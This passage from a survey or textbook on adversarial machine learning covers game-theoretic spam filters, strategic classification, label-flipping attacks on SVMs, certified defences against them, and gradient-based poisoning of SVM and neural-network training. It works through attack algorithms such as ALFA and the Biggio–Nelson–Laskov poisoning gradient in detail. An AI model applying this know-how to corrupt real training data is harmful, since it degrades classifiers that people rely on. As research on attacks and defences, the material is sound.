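Both studies used the same four collections: 169,612 emails from a provider (2007–2010), 128,117 from mailing lists with spam added (1999–2006), 108,178 private emails (2005–2010), and 75,496 from a public test set covering only a few months of 2007. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of a collection. They divided the later mail into 20 consecutive periods, giving 80 comparisons for each pair of filters. They scored each filter by the harmonic mean of precision and the share of spam caught, averaged over 20 training samples. The table counts statistically significant wins and losses.

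| Filter | Against SVM | Against logistic regression | Against worst-case SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression (2012) | 57–8 | 59–5 | 57–5 |
| Nash SVM (2012) | 65–2 | 71–2 | 57–3 |
| Stackelberg, linear loss (2011) | 54–6 | 48–6 | 23–20 |
| Stackelberg, logistic loss (2011) | 69–6 | 57–5 | 30–18 |
| Stackelberg, zero-sum loss (2011) | 50–8 | 29–0 | 10–39 |

The worst-case SVM follows Globerson, Roweis and Teo. Its adversary could rescale features in 2011 and delete up to 25 words from each spam message in 2012.

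Comparing the Stackelberg filters with one another gives the best evidence that a zero-sum model is too pessimistic. The filters share the learner's loss and differ only in the data generator's objective, and the logistic version won 48 comparisons with the zero-sum version and lost 9. The order of moves mattered much less. The logistic Stackelberg filter won 16 comparisons with Nash logistic regression and lost 14.

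On the 2007 test set, the game-based filters had little or no advantage, probably because mail changes little in a few months. Their lead on the provider's mail shrank as the number of training messages grew to 3,200. One of the Nash algorithms took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

These results show that the filters hold up well over time, but the spammers in the collections were not responding to these filters, which they had never seen. Mail also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. In a separate test, Brückner and colleagues simulated a data generator that plays the equilibrium exactly. On the provider's mail, Nash logistic regression then scored 0.925 and ordinary logistic regression 0.912, a gain of 0.013 for the Nash filter. When the data generator changed nothing, the Nash filter scored 0.924 and the ordinary filter 0.957, a larger loss of 0.033.

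### Choosing features that last

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, reversed the order of moves, so that the adversary first chooses how to transform the malicious inputs and the designer then trains the best classifier for the transformed data. The adversary anticipates this and picks the transformation that will be most profitable after retraining. Brückner and Scheffer objected that an adversary who discloses the attack in advance leaves the learner with an ordinary learning problem. That is true of the second move, but Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues wanted to know which features will still be useful once both sides have adapted. The answer is useful to a designer, who has to choose the features early but can adjust the weights later.

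The three features compared each have a mean of 1 among legitimate inputs and a variance of 1 in both classes. The adversary gains 1 if a malicious input gets through, minus a penalty for each unit of change to the input.

| Mean among malicious inputs | Penalty per unit | Error before any change | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

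The third feature separates the original classes best but performs worst at equilibrium, because the adversary can change it without penalty. Changing the first carries the largest penalty, but the second still performs better at equilibrium. Initial performance can be even more misleading for combinations of features. In a simulation with five features, one pair's error rose from 2.3% to about 30% after an approximate equilibrium attack, while another's rose from 7.7% to only 12.5%.

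Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also tested the model on 5,850 loan applications to an online lender. A naive Bayes classifier identified good and bad loans with 90% accuracy. If applicants could alter everything at no cost, accuracy fell to about 61%. If improving any of five features, such as the credit score, cost $500 per level, it fell only to 72%, and other costs between $300 and $600 gave similar results. They concluded that the lender need not prepare for the worst case. The comparison illustrates the method better than it predicts fraud, because they computed the applicants' changes instead of observing them. They also created some of the bad loans by altering applications the lender had removed, for example by tripling the debt ratios and cutting the incomes to a third.

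### Retraining until no attack pays

All these methods tie the designer to particular losses, costs or classifiers. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, proposed a procedure called RAD that works with any learning algorithm and any model of the attacker:

1. Train a classifier on the current data.
2. For each original malicious example, find the attacker's best evasion of that classifier.
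3. Add the evasions that are new to the training data, labelled as malicious, and go back to step 1. Stop when there are none.

In the threshold example, the first round gives a threshold of 0.5, and the spammer replies with a message at 0.5. RAD adds this message but keeps the original at 2, so the next threshold is −0.25. Evasion is no longer worthwhile for the spammer, and the procedure stops. RAD avoids the cycle by keeping earlier examples, as Teo and colleagues' method does.

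When RAD stops, its training data already contain the attacker's best reply to the final classifier. The training loss therefore includes the loss from that attack, plus the losses on the original messages and on earlier attacks, none of which can be negative. So the loss under attack cannot exceed the training loss, which the designer can see. The guarantee covers only the training examples, and it fails if the designer later removes or reweights the added messages to rebalance the classes.

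It also fails if the real attacker finds better evasions than the simulated one. Finding the best evasion is often NP-hard, so Li and colleagues search for a good one by improving one feature at a time and restarting from random points. On Enron emails with 30 yes-or-no features, RAD did nearly as well as an exact method, which cannot handle more than 10 to 30 features. RAD usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

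### Wrong costs and irrational spammers

The designer in the threshold example must know the spammer's costs. If a unit of change costs 0.4 instead of 0.5, the spammer can evade a threshold of −0.1 at a cost of 0.84 and still profit. A threshold just below −0.5 would stop him. But if a unit costs less than a third, he can profitably move his spam to −1, and no threshold works. Even at a unit cost of 0.5, a spammer who misjudges his own interests and pays 1.05 to gain 1 gets past the −0.1 threshold.

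Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate the penalty for change, ρ_G, from mail slightly newer than the training data. Varying ρ_G had almost no effect on accuracy on that mail, although it mattered on later mail, so they used one fixed value for each type of filter. They concluded that ρ_G is hard to estimate without labelled future mail or some other knowledge of the senders. This is a serious limitation, because ρ_G distinguishes a realistic spammer from a worst-case one.

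The Nash model needs more assumptions than the Stackelberg model. Brückner and Scheffer warn that a learner may be unwise to play a Nash equilibrium if the adversary can probe the filter or doesn't play the equilibrium too. The Stackelberg model allows for both cases, but still assumes that the adversary minimises a known cost. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) criticises both models for requiring unrestricted features, when spam filters typically record only whether a word occurs. In its experiments, an exact method and RAD both tolerated some error in the assumed attacker. This suggests that a rough cost model can be good enough, provided the real attacker responds broadly as the designer expects.

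### Strategic classification

People also adapt to classifiers that decide on loans, jobs or school places, and many of these people are not adversaries. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a school that finds that children from homes with many books do well. If the school selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents can buy books without reading them. In the paper's Stackelberg game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant then changes the input at a cost. Jury wants to classify the original input correctly. Contestant's payoff is +1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so Contestant changes the input only if this costs less than 2.

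Suppose each book costs 0.02 and the school wants families that originally own more than 100. If it asks for 100, a family with two books can buy the other 98 for 1.96. If it asks for 200, a family with 100 books would have to pay 2 and doesn't buy them, while a family with 101 pays 1.98 and gets in. Asking for 200 therefore makes all the school's decisions correct.

This works because the cost is separable, which means it has the form

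c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

An applicant can profitably reach an accepted input y if c₂(y) < c₁(x) + 2. Only the accepted input with the lowest c₂ matters, so whatever classifier Jury publishes, the outcome depends on whether c₁(x) is above some threshold. Hardt and colleagues used this to design an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. They measured that accuracy on the whole population, whereas Brückner and Scheffer used the training sample. They tested the approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat an ordinary SVM after even a small amount of gaming, although the assumed costs were only roughly right.

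The school's solution burdens honest families. One with 150 books already qualifies, but must buy 50 more to be admitted. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a similar example of qualified people who need extra effort to be accepted. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), applicants don't know the classifier exactly and estimate it from data. A family with 110 books that wrongly believes the school requires 220 would expect to pay 2.20, give up, and miss a place it should have had.

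*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) considers a learner who can observe many rounds. It measures the learner by its Stackelberg regret, the difference between its average loss and that of the best fixed classifier, accounting for how differently people would have responded to that classifier.

With general costs, even approximating Jury's best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the game as one of the problems in which a prediction changes the data it is about. It considers weaker goals than the global optimum, such as a local optimum or a stable classifier, which is already the best one for the data that results from its use.

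*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a game in which a firm announces a classifier and people respond by either gaming it or improving, a choice that spammers don't have. A borrower who pays off debts may get a better credit score and also become more likely to repay the next loan, so a lender that tried to prevent every response to its classifier would discourage changes it wants.

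## Flipped labels in the training data of support vector machines

The adversaries in these games change inputs but leave the labels correct, whereas some attackers can change only the labels. A collaborative spam filter learns from its users' reports, so anyone with an account can report legitimate mail as spam or vouch for real spam. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) also mentions PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that can learn from users' verdicts on the files they submit. Buying labels from crowds of paid workers carries a similar risk. Researchers call an attack that changes only training labels a label flip. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, by contrast, the attacker wrote the messages and the victim labelled them correctly.

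An attacker who can flip at most L of the n training labels wants the retrained SVM to make as many errors as possible. Each flip changes the classifier and therefore the effect of the next flip, so the attacker can't rank the labels once and flip the top L. Trying every set is also infeasible. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, calculated that there are over 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and the attacker would have to train an SVM for each. They started such a search on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month. The problem is NP-hard, so the attacks below all use shortcuts, and the worst possible set of flips may do more damage than any of these attacks did.

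### Random flips and chosen flips

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, gave an early method for choosing which labels to flip. Their attack generates many candidate sets of flips, trains an SVM with each and keeps the set that causes the highest test error.

The attack favours points that the original SVM classifies confidently. Most of these are not support vectors, so they do not affect the boundary. A point with a signed score of 2, for example, has a hinge loss of 0, but flipping its label raises its loss under the old boundary to 3. Retraining then moves the boundary towards the point, and its multiplier can rise to C.

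The attack also draws a random hyperplane and tends to flip positive points on one side and negative points on the other, so that the flips all turn the boundary the same way. Many random flips cancel each other out because they lack this coordination.

### Correcting the kernel matrix

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also proposed a defence, which allows for wrong labels during training. Suppose each label flips independently with probability μ. Let εᵢ be 1 if label i flips and 0 if it doesn't, so that yᵢ becomes yᵢ(1 − 2εᵢ). In the objective of the SVM's dual problem, labels appear only in the products yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), which become

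yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ)(1 − 2εᵢ)(1 − 2εⱼ)

The factor 1 − 2εᵢ equals 1 with probability 1 − μ and −1 with probability μ, so its average is 1 − 2μ. Flips at two different points are independent, so the average product of their factors is (1 − 2μ)². On the diagonal, where i = j, the factor is squared, which always gives 1. The corrected SVM therefore multiplies every off-diagonal entry by (1 − 2μ)² and leaves the diagonal unchanged.

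With μ = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.8² = 0.64. Counting cases gives the same number. The product of the two labels stays the same in the 82% of cases where both or neither flips and changes sign in the 18% where exactly one flips, so the average multiplier is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

This correction spreads influence over more training points. Shrinking only the off-diagonal entries is the same as multiplying the whole matrix by 0.64 and then adding back 0.36 of the original diagonal. The added part contributes 0.18 Σᵢ αᵢ²K(xᵢ, xᵢ) to the objective. Because the multipliers are squared, one multiplier of 4 contributes four times as much as four multipliers of 1 if the points have equal diagonal entries.

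In the three-point example from the introduction to SVMs, the class −1 points (1, 1) and (2, 0) had multipliers of 0.4 and 0. The correction changes these to about 0.227 and 0.005 for μ = 0.1, and to 0.142 and 0.036 for μ = 0.2. At μ = 0.2, the point (2, 0), which had no influence without the correction, has a fifth of its class's total multiplier.

The designer has to guess μ, and the derivation assumes that the flips are independent, whereas a careful attacker coordinates them. When Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attacked an SVM with this correction, it resisted random flips, but chosen flips still did serious damage. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* offers another countermeasure, also motivated by the danger of relying on a small subset of the training points.

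### Alternating between two easier problems

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert replaced the search through all possible sets of label flips with a problem that standard solvers can handle. Their attack, ALFA, looks for flipped labels that the original SVM fits badly but a new SVM can fit well. Retraining on those labels should produce a classifier very different from the original.

Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the original SVM's hinge losses on point i with its label kept and flipped, and let Uᵢ and Vᵢ be the new SVM's losses. With qᵢ = 1 for a flipped label and 0 for a kept one, the attacker's problem is

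minimise over q, w and b: ½ w·w + C Σᵢ [(1 − qᵢ)(Uᵢ − uᵢ) + qᵢ(Vᵢ − vᵢ)]

subject to Σᵢ qᵢ ≤ L

ALFA allows qᵢ to take any value between 0 and 1 and alternates between two steps. With q fixed, it trains an SVM on data in which every point appears twice, once with its original label, weighted by 1 − qᵢ, and once with the flipped label, weighted by qᵢ. With the SVM fixed, it chooses q by solving a linear program, which puts the flips where they lower the sum most. When neither step improves the result, ALFA flips the labels with the largest qᵢ.

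Suppose the original SVM gives two points signed scores of 2 and 0.2, and the new SVM gives both −0.5. For the first point, which the original SVM classifies more confidently, the losses are u = 0, v = 3, U = 1.5 and V = 0.5, so flipping its label changes the sum by (0.5 − 3) − (1.5 − 0) = −4. Flipping the second point's label changes the sum by only −1.4, so ALFA flips the first point before the second.

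ALFA usually converged within 5 to 10 rounds and took about 3 seconds for 300 examples. In two-dimensional tests with 100 training points, flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed the error. Flipping 20 labels chosen by ALFA raised the error of an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel from 3.2% to 32.4% when the true boundary was a straight line, and from 5.1% to 40.8% when it was a parabola.

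Xiao, Xiao and Eckert then compared ALFA with three other strategies on ten public data sets, using 200 training and 800 test examples from each. The other strategies flipped labels at random, flipped the labels of the points nearest the boundary, or flipped the labels of the points furthest from it. For five of the data sets, the table gives the percentage of labels each strategy had to flip to raise the error to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

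| Data set | Linear: random / nearest / furthest / ALFA | RBF: random / nearest / furthest / ALFA |
|---|---|---|
| a9a | 43.7 / 72.2 / 27.1 / 29.8 | 31.5 / 74.9 / 18.8 / 12.0 |
| acoustic | 41.5 / 77.4 / 18.8 / 17.3 | 16.3 / 36.8 / 10.2 / 7.1 |
| covtype | 37.0 / 74.4 / 24.6 / 22.6 | 6.6 / 55.8 / 4.3 / 2.2 |
| dna | 42.5 / 51.6 / 45.8 / 44.2 | 40.9 / 63.7 / 31.6 / 17.0 |
| satimage | 45.4 / 70.3 / 29.8 / 25.5 | 41.8 / 68.8 / 28.7 / 22.3 |

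ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten data sets with the RBF kernel. With a linear kernel, flipping the furthest points worked at least as well on five of the ten.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attribute the weakness of the RBF kernel to the larger space it maps the points into. The points lie further apart there, so one wrong label can move the boundary more. But some of these classifiers were already poor before the attack. On covtype, the error with the RBF kernel was above 35% with almost no flips, so four or five more could not reduce accuracy much further. All the SVMs also used the same value of C for every dataset.

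### Seven strategies against tuned classifiers

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues chose C and the kernel width separately for each data set by cross-validation, which made the test fairer. They compared seven strategies, the four above and three more elaborate ones, using 500 training examples from each of five data sets. One of the three treats the labels as continuous numbers and follows the gradient of the SVM's loss. Another is a version of Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's attack that keeps the flips that tilt the boundary most. The last, correlated clusters, starts from single flips and repeatedly changes one label at a time, keeping the sets that cause the most errors. Correlated clusters was often the most damaging strategy, but it took much longer to run.

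With 20% of the labels flipped, ALFA and the three new attacks raised the error to nearly 50%, while the simple strategies barely reached 30%. The elaborate attacks had similar effects on both kernels. This suggests that the large gap between kernels in the 2012 experiments arose partly because the classifiers had not been tuned.

The RBF kernel did not protect the SVM from flipped labels either, although earlier theoretical work had recommended bounded kernels such as RBF. A bounded kernel limits the effect of moving a training point far away, but flipping labels doesn't move any points. On two-dimensional data with a parabolic boundary, flipping 20 of 200 labels raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%.

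### Attackers who cannot see the training data

All these experiments assume that the attacker knows the whole training set and can flip any label in it. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues wanted to measure the greatest possible damage, and left the study of attackers with limited knowledge to future work. An attacker with a few email accounts, for example, can see and mislabel only the mail in those accounts.

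Such an attacker could use a surrogate SVM to learn which kinds of message are worth mislabelling. This would probably work fairly well against a linear SVM, because flipping the labels of the points furthest from the boundary requires only a rough idea of where the boundary is, and did about as much damage as ALFA. With an RBF kernel, the best flips depend more on which other training points lie nearby, which a surrogate data set would reproduce less accurately.

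Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, also expect attackers to use a surrogate SVM if they cannot see the real one. But they train their defence, FLORAL, against an attacker who can see the multipliers, so as not to rely on secrecy. In each round, the simulated attacker flips the labels of a random few of the points with the largest multipliers, and the SVM takes one training step on the altered data. As the number of flipped labels grew in tests on film reviews, FLORAL kept more of its accuracy than RoBERTa, a language model trained on the same flipped labels.

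The attacker in FLORAL flips the labels of influential points, whereas the attacker in Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's work prefers points with no influence. Bal and colleagues argue that a wrong label far from the boundary is easy to notice. An attacker who expects someone to inspect the labels may therefore accept less damage per flip, so a defender should test against both kinds of attack.

### Guarantees against every set of flips

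A defence that withstands all known attacks may still fail against a better one. A certificate is a proof that no set of up to r flips can change a given prediction. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such proofs by adding label noise on purpose. Imagine flipping every training label with probability q, training a classifier, and repeating this for every possible outcome of the flips. The final prediction is the majority vote. If the winning class has a share p of the vote, the prediction cannot change as long as

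r ≤ log[1/(4p(1 − p))] / [2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)]

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.99, the right-hand side is about 4.8, so flipping up to four labels cannot change the prediction. With q = 0.1 and the same vote, it is 0.9, which guarantees nothing. More noise gives a stronger guarantee for the same vote but makes a 99% majority harder to reach. Rosenfeld and colleagues used linear least-squares classifiers, which let them calculate a bound on p instead of training thousands of models. On a task of telling dogs from fish, 81.3% of predictions were correct and certified against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%.

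This method certifies the majority vote, not an ordinary SVM, and it can underestimate how many flips a prediction would survive. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) showed how to determine exactly whether a prediction survives, for an SVM with any kernel. They search for the labels that push a test input's score furthest towards the other class, with the multipliers constrained to be those that training on these labels would produce. They use the SVM's optimality conditions, which sort the training points by whether their multipliers are 0, C or in between, to turn this bilevel problem into a single mixed-integer linear program. If even the worst score keeps its sign, the prediction is safe. The program has three yes-or-no variables per training label, so it is practical only for up to a few hundred labels.

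### From kernels to wide neural networks

The same certificate applies to neural networks if they are wide enough. The neural tangent kernel measures how similarly two inputs affect a network's training. It is the average dot product of the gradients of the network's output at those inputs. In the limit of infinite width, a network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer's weights gives the same predictions as an SVM with this kernel. A finite network's predictions get closer to the SVM's as its layers get wider. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) had already used this connection to certify networks against altered inputs, but its certificates were not exact.

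Sabanayagam and colleagues applied their method to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using the links between them. They tested it on a two-class version of the Cora-ML citation data with 20 labelled papers, and allowed one label to be flipped. The most robust network they report was certifiably correct on 79.1% of the other papers, while a neural network that ignored the links was certifiably correct on only 22.7%.

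In these figures, the attacker can choose a different flip for each test paper. A real attacker has to choose one set of flips for all of them, and a second, collective certificate covers this case. With four flips, the individual certificates could not guarantee any predictions, but the collective one showed that, for the networks compared, over 40% would stay the same under any attack. The guaranteed share barely fell between three and six flips, and Sabanayagam and colleagues do not know why.

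Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made exact certificates practical for much larger data sets by choosing a very small C. In an SVM without the offset b, every multiplier equals C, whatever the labels, if

maxᵢ Σⱼ |K(xᵢ, xⱼ)| ≤ 1/C

Under this condition, raising any multiplier lowers the dual objective even when all the others are at their upper bound, so every multiplier reaches that bound. The SVM then becomes a weighted vote, the sign of Σᵢ yᵢK(xᵢ, x), and the attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels of the points that contribute most to the current prediction. If the contributions are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, the total is 1.7. Flipping the first label lowers the total to 0.5, and also flipping the second lowers it to −0.5. No single flip changes the prediction, but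 some pairs do.

Finding the exact answer for two classes thus takes little more than sorting, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues extended the method to several classes. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, they could certify some correct predictions against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. An earlier method splits the training data into many parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote, so each flip can affect only one classifier. In its published evaluation, this method certified no predictions beyond 500 flips. It assumes that every flip changes a vote, so a lead of 21 votes guarantees safety against only ten flips.

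Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculated how many flips each voter could withstand. When they used a different type of classifier, based on regression, ten voters gave a median guarantee of 219 flips and a thousand voters gave 173, because splitting the data more finely had made each voter easier to corrupt.

With 200 training points, an RBF kernel and an average similarity of 0.1 between points, C would have to be below about 0.05, compared with 1 in the 2012 experiments. A C this small keeps the SVM from fitting unusual examples closely, including correctly labelled ones, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy remained competitive. A separate network had learned its features from the training images without using labels. The certificate assumes that these images are trustworthy, so it does not cover an attacker who can alter or add images.

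## Crafted training points that damage support vector machines

An attacker who can add training inputs can also design them to do the most damage. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied flipped labels in 2011, and in 2012 they showed how to compute such inputs in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. Earlier attacks on training data had targeted simpler learners, such as spam filters that score each word separately and detectors that average their training points. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the three chose SVMs because they were popular, well grounded in theory and closer to the state of the art.

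They presented the paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and it won the conference's Test of Time award ten years later. The awards committee called it one of the earliest and most influential papers on poisoning and credited it with starting a thorough investigation of the problem. The University of Liechtenstein, where Laskov held a chair, reports that the paper won as the most significant of the 244 presented at ICML in 2012.

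### The best place for one point

The attacker adds a single training point x_c with a fixed label y_c and chooses only its position. To measure the damage, the attacker uses a validation set, which consists of labelled points that are not in the training data:

maximise over x_c: L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖf(xₖ))

where f(x) = w·x + b is the score of an SVM trained on the original data plus (x_c, y_c)

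The attacker solves a bilevel problem, maximising the hinge loss rather than the number of errors. The number of errors changes only in jumps, so the attacker can't use it to decide where to move the training point next.

L can have many local peaks, and no efficient method is sure to find the highest, so the attack climbs in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest, and moves x_c a short way in that direction. Each move also changes the trained classifier, and the gradient has to account for this. The attacker could measure the change by altering each pixel slightly and retraining, but for an image of 784 pixels this would take 784 rounds of training per step. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov instead calculated how the classifier changes as x_c moves.

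### How the SVM responds to a small move

Let Q_ij = yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), where K is the kernel, and let gᵢ measure how far point i lies beyond its margin:

gᵢ = yᵢf(xᵢ) − 1 = Σⱼ Q_ijαⱼ + yᵢb − 1

An SVM is optimal when Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0 and every training point fits one of three types. Non-support vectors have αᵢ = 0 and gᵢ > 0, support vectors have gᵢ = 0, and error vectors have αᵢ = C and gᵢ < 0.

Suppose x_c moves very slightly. A point with gᵢ = 0.3 stays beyond its margin, so its multiplier stays at 0. An error vector with gᵢ = −0.3 still violates its margin, so its multiplier stays at C. The support vectors' multipliers and the offset b must adjust to keep the support vectors exactly on the margin. They adjust smoothly until a point changes type, when a different set of equations applies.

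Let a prime denote the rate of change as one coordinate of x_c increases. Differentiating the conditions for optimality gives

Σⱼ Q_ijαⱼ′ + yᵢb′ + α_cQ_ic′ = 0 for every support vector i

Σⱼ yⱼαⱼ′ = 0

Both sums run over the support vectors. Ten support vectors, for example, give eleven linear equations in eleven unknowns, the ten rates αⱼ′ and b′. The equations treat α_c as constant, which is correct when the attack point is an error vector and α_c equals C.

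For example, suppose C = 1 and the training data consist of (−1, 0) in class −1 and (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) in class +1. The attacker adds a copy of (0.5, 0) with the label −1. Retraining gives w = (1, 0) and b = 0. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 0) are support vectors with multipliers of 0.5, while (0.5, 0) and its mislabelled copy are error vectors with multipliers of 1.

If the attacker moves the copy to the right, the equations give α′ = 0.5 for both support vectors and b′ = 0. These changes exactly cancel the effect of the move on w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, so the boundary stays where it is. If the attacker moves the copy upwards, the other multipliers don't change, so the move changes w. Once the copy reaches (0.5, 1), w is (1, −1). The score of a validation point of class +1 at (0.8, 1) has then fallen from 0.8 to −0.2, so the classifier gets it wrong, and the point's hinge loss has risen from 0.2 to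 1.2. These equations hold until the copy reaches a height of about 1.22, where it lies on its own margin and becomes a support vector.

### The gradient

The value of g for a validation point k changes for three reasons. The support vectors' multipliers change, the attack point's similarity to k changes, and the offset changes:

gₖ′ = Σⱼ Q_kjαⱼ′ + α_cQ_kc′ + yₖb′

Only validation points with gₖ < 0 contribute to the loss, so L′ is the sum of −gₖ′ over those points. The remaining step is to solve the linear system and insert the result. Let Q_ss be the matrix of the values Q_ij among the support vectors, y_s the vector of their labels, Q_sc the vector of their values with the attack point, and Q_ks the row of their values with k. If Q_ss has an inverse, define v = Q_ss⁻¹y_s and ζ = y_s·v. Then

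b′ = −(α_c/ζ) vᵀQ_sc′

α′ = −(α_c/ζ)(ζQ_ss⁻¹ − vvᵀ)Q_sc′

L′ = −α_c Σₖ (MₖQ_sc′ + Q_kc′), with Mₖ = −(1/ζ)[Q_ks(ζQ_ss⁻¹ − vvᵀ) + yₖvᵀ]

(The paper prints the formula for L′ without the leading minus sign, but its definition of the loss requires one.) Mₖ is the same for every coordinate of x_c, so the attacker computes it once per step and reuses it for all 784 pixels.

### Kernels and real inputs

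The direction of the move enters the formula only through Q_sc′ and Q_kc′, the rates at which the attack point's kernel values change. Switching to another kernel therefore requires only its derivative with respect to x_c:

| Kernel | K(xᵢ, x_c) | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | xᵢ·x_c | xᵢ |
| Polynomial | (xᵢ·x_c + R)ᵈ | d(xᵢ·x_c + R)ᵈ⁻¹xᵢ |
| Radial basis function (RBF) | exp(−γ\|xᵢ − x_c\|²) | 2γK(xᵢ, x_c)(xᵢ − x_c) |

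The derivative of the linear kernel does not depend on the attack point's position, so moving the point further out can keep increasing the damage. The derivative of the RBF kernel contains the kernel value K, which is close to 0 for distant points, so an attack point mainly affects its own neighbourhood.

The attacker can use these derivatives to work out how to change the input itself. For nonlinear kernels, earlier methods, such as those of Brückner and Scheffer and of Kloft and Laskov, could construct attack points only in the kernel's larger space. Many points in that space do not correspond to any input the attacker could submit. In Ventura's example of two nested squares, the added third coordinate is (x₁² + x₂² − 5)/3. The input (1, 1) therefore has a third coordinate of −1, and no input corresponds to the point (1, 1, 2).

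It can also be hard to construct a real object that has the features an attacker has chosen. An image is its list of pixel values, but a spam filter may process an email in complicated ways before it has a list of numbers. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov left open how to write an email that produces the features their attack requires.

### Climbing to a peak

The attack starts from a copy of any training point of one class, with its label flipped to the other. This starting point must clearly violate the margin for its new label. If it lies too close to the margin's edge, it may stop being a support vector as it moves. Its multiplier α_c then becomes 0, which makes the whole gradient 0 and stops the attack.

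The attacker uses a small, fixed step length. Trying several lengths and keeping the best, as climbing methods often do, would require retraining for each trial, and the gradient is reliable only while every point keeps its type. After each step, the attacker retrains the SVM starting from the existing solution, which also updates the points' types. The attack ends when a step raises the validation loss by less than a set amount. With a linear kernel, the loss may never level off, so the attacker must also confine the attack point to a region around the data.

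The paper illustrates this with two classes of points in the plane, drawn from normal distributions centred on (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) with a variance of 0.6 in each direction. The training set has 25 points per class and the validation set 500. Because the data has only two dimensions, it is practical to train an SVM for every position of the attack point on a fine grid and map the resulting loss. With a linear kernel, the attack point moved to a corner of the square it was confined to. With an RBF kernel, it stopped at a local peak of the hinge loss, which was also the position with the highest classification error in the area. The maps of hinge loss and classification error looked much alike, which supports using one in place of the other.

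### One added digit

The main experiments used three pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov trained linear SVMs with C = 1 on 100 images, used 500 more for validation, and measured the final error on MNIST's separate test images. In the runs they show, adding one image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

Each attack began with a mislabelled image, such as a 7 with the label 1, so the error at the first step shows the effect of a single random label flip. The error rose well above that level as the attack went on. The images also changed in ways a person can recognise. The bottom of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, the bottom of the 9 became rounder like an 8, and a ring of noise around the 4 made it look more like a 0.

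Biggio and colleagues explain in their later chapter that they ran each single-point attack from five starting images and kept the best result, so these were favourable runs. When they added several points one after another without restarts, and averaged over many random training sets, the attack points had to make up at least 4% to 6% of the training data to reach an error of 15% to 20%. The results also varied widely between training sets, which they attributed to the small samples. An attacker who knows the training data can restart as often as necessary, so choosing the best of five is a legitimate part of a worst-case attack, but an arbitrary attack image would usually do less damage.

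The experiment has other limits. The training set has only 100 images, so one added image is 1% of the data. The attacker also knows all the training images and chooses the label, which a spammer usually cannot do. The defender trains on every example it receives without first checking for any odd ones, such as a 7 labeled 1.

### Learners without an exact solution

The 2012 derivation replaces the training problem with its conditions for optimality, so it works only if training satisfies those conditions accurately. Developers rarely train neural networks to that precision, and the conditions would involve all of a network's parameters. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) therefore differentiates the training procedure instead.

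Suppose each training step moves the model's parameters slightly down the slope of the training loss. Each step depends on the attack point, both directly and through the parameters from the previous step. The attacker starts from the final parameters and works backwards, adding up the attack point's effect on each step. Storing the parameters after every step would take too much memory for a large network, so the method recovers them by running the training steps in reverse.

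In a one-parameter example, the training loss is ½(w − x_c)², w starts at 0, and each step covers half the remaining distance to x_c. After two steps w is 0.75x_c, so moving x_c by one unit moves w by 0.75. Working backwards through the steps gives the same total. The last step contributes 0.5, and the first contributes 0.25 because the last step halves its initial effect of 0.5. With complete training, w would move by 1, but the attacker wants the response of a learner that stops after two steps, which this method provides.

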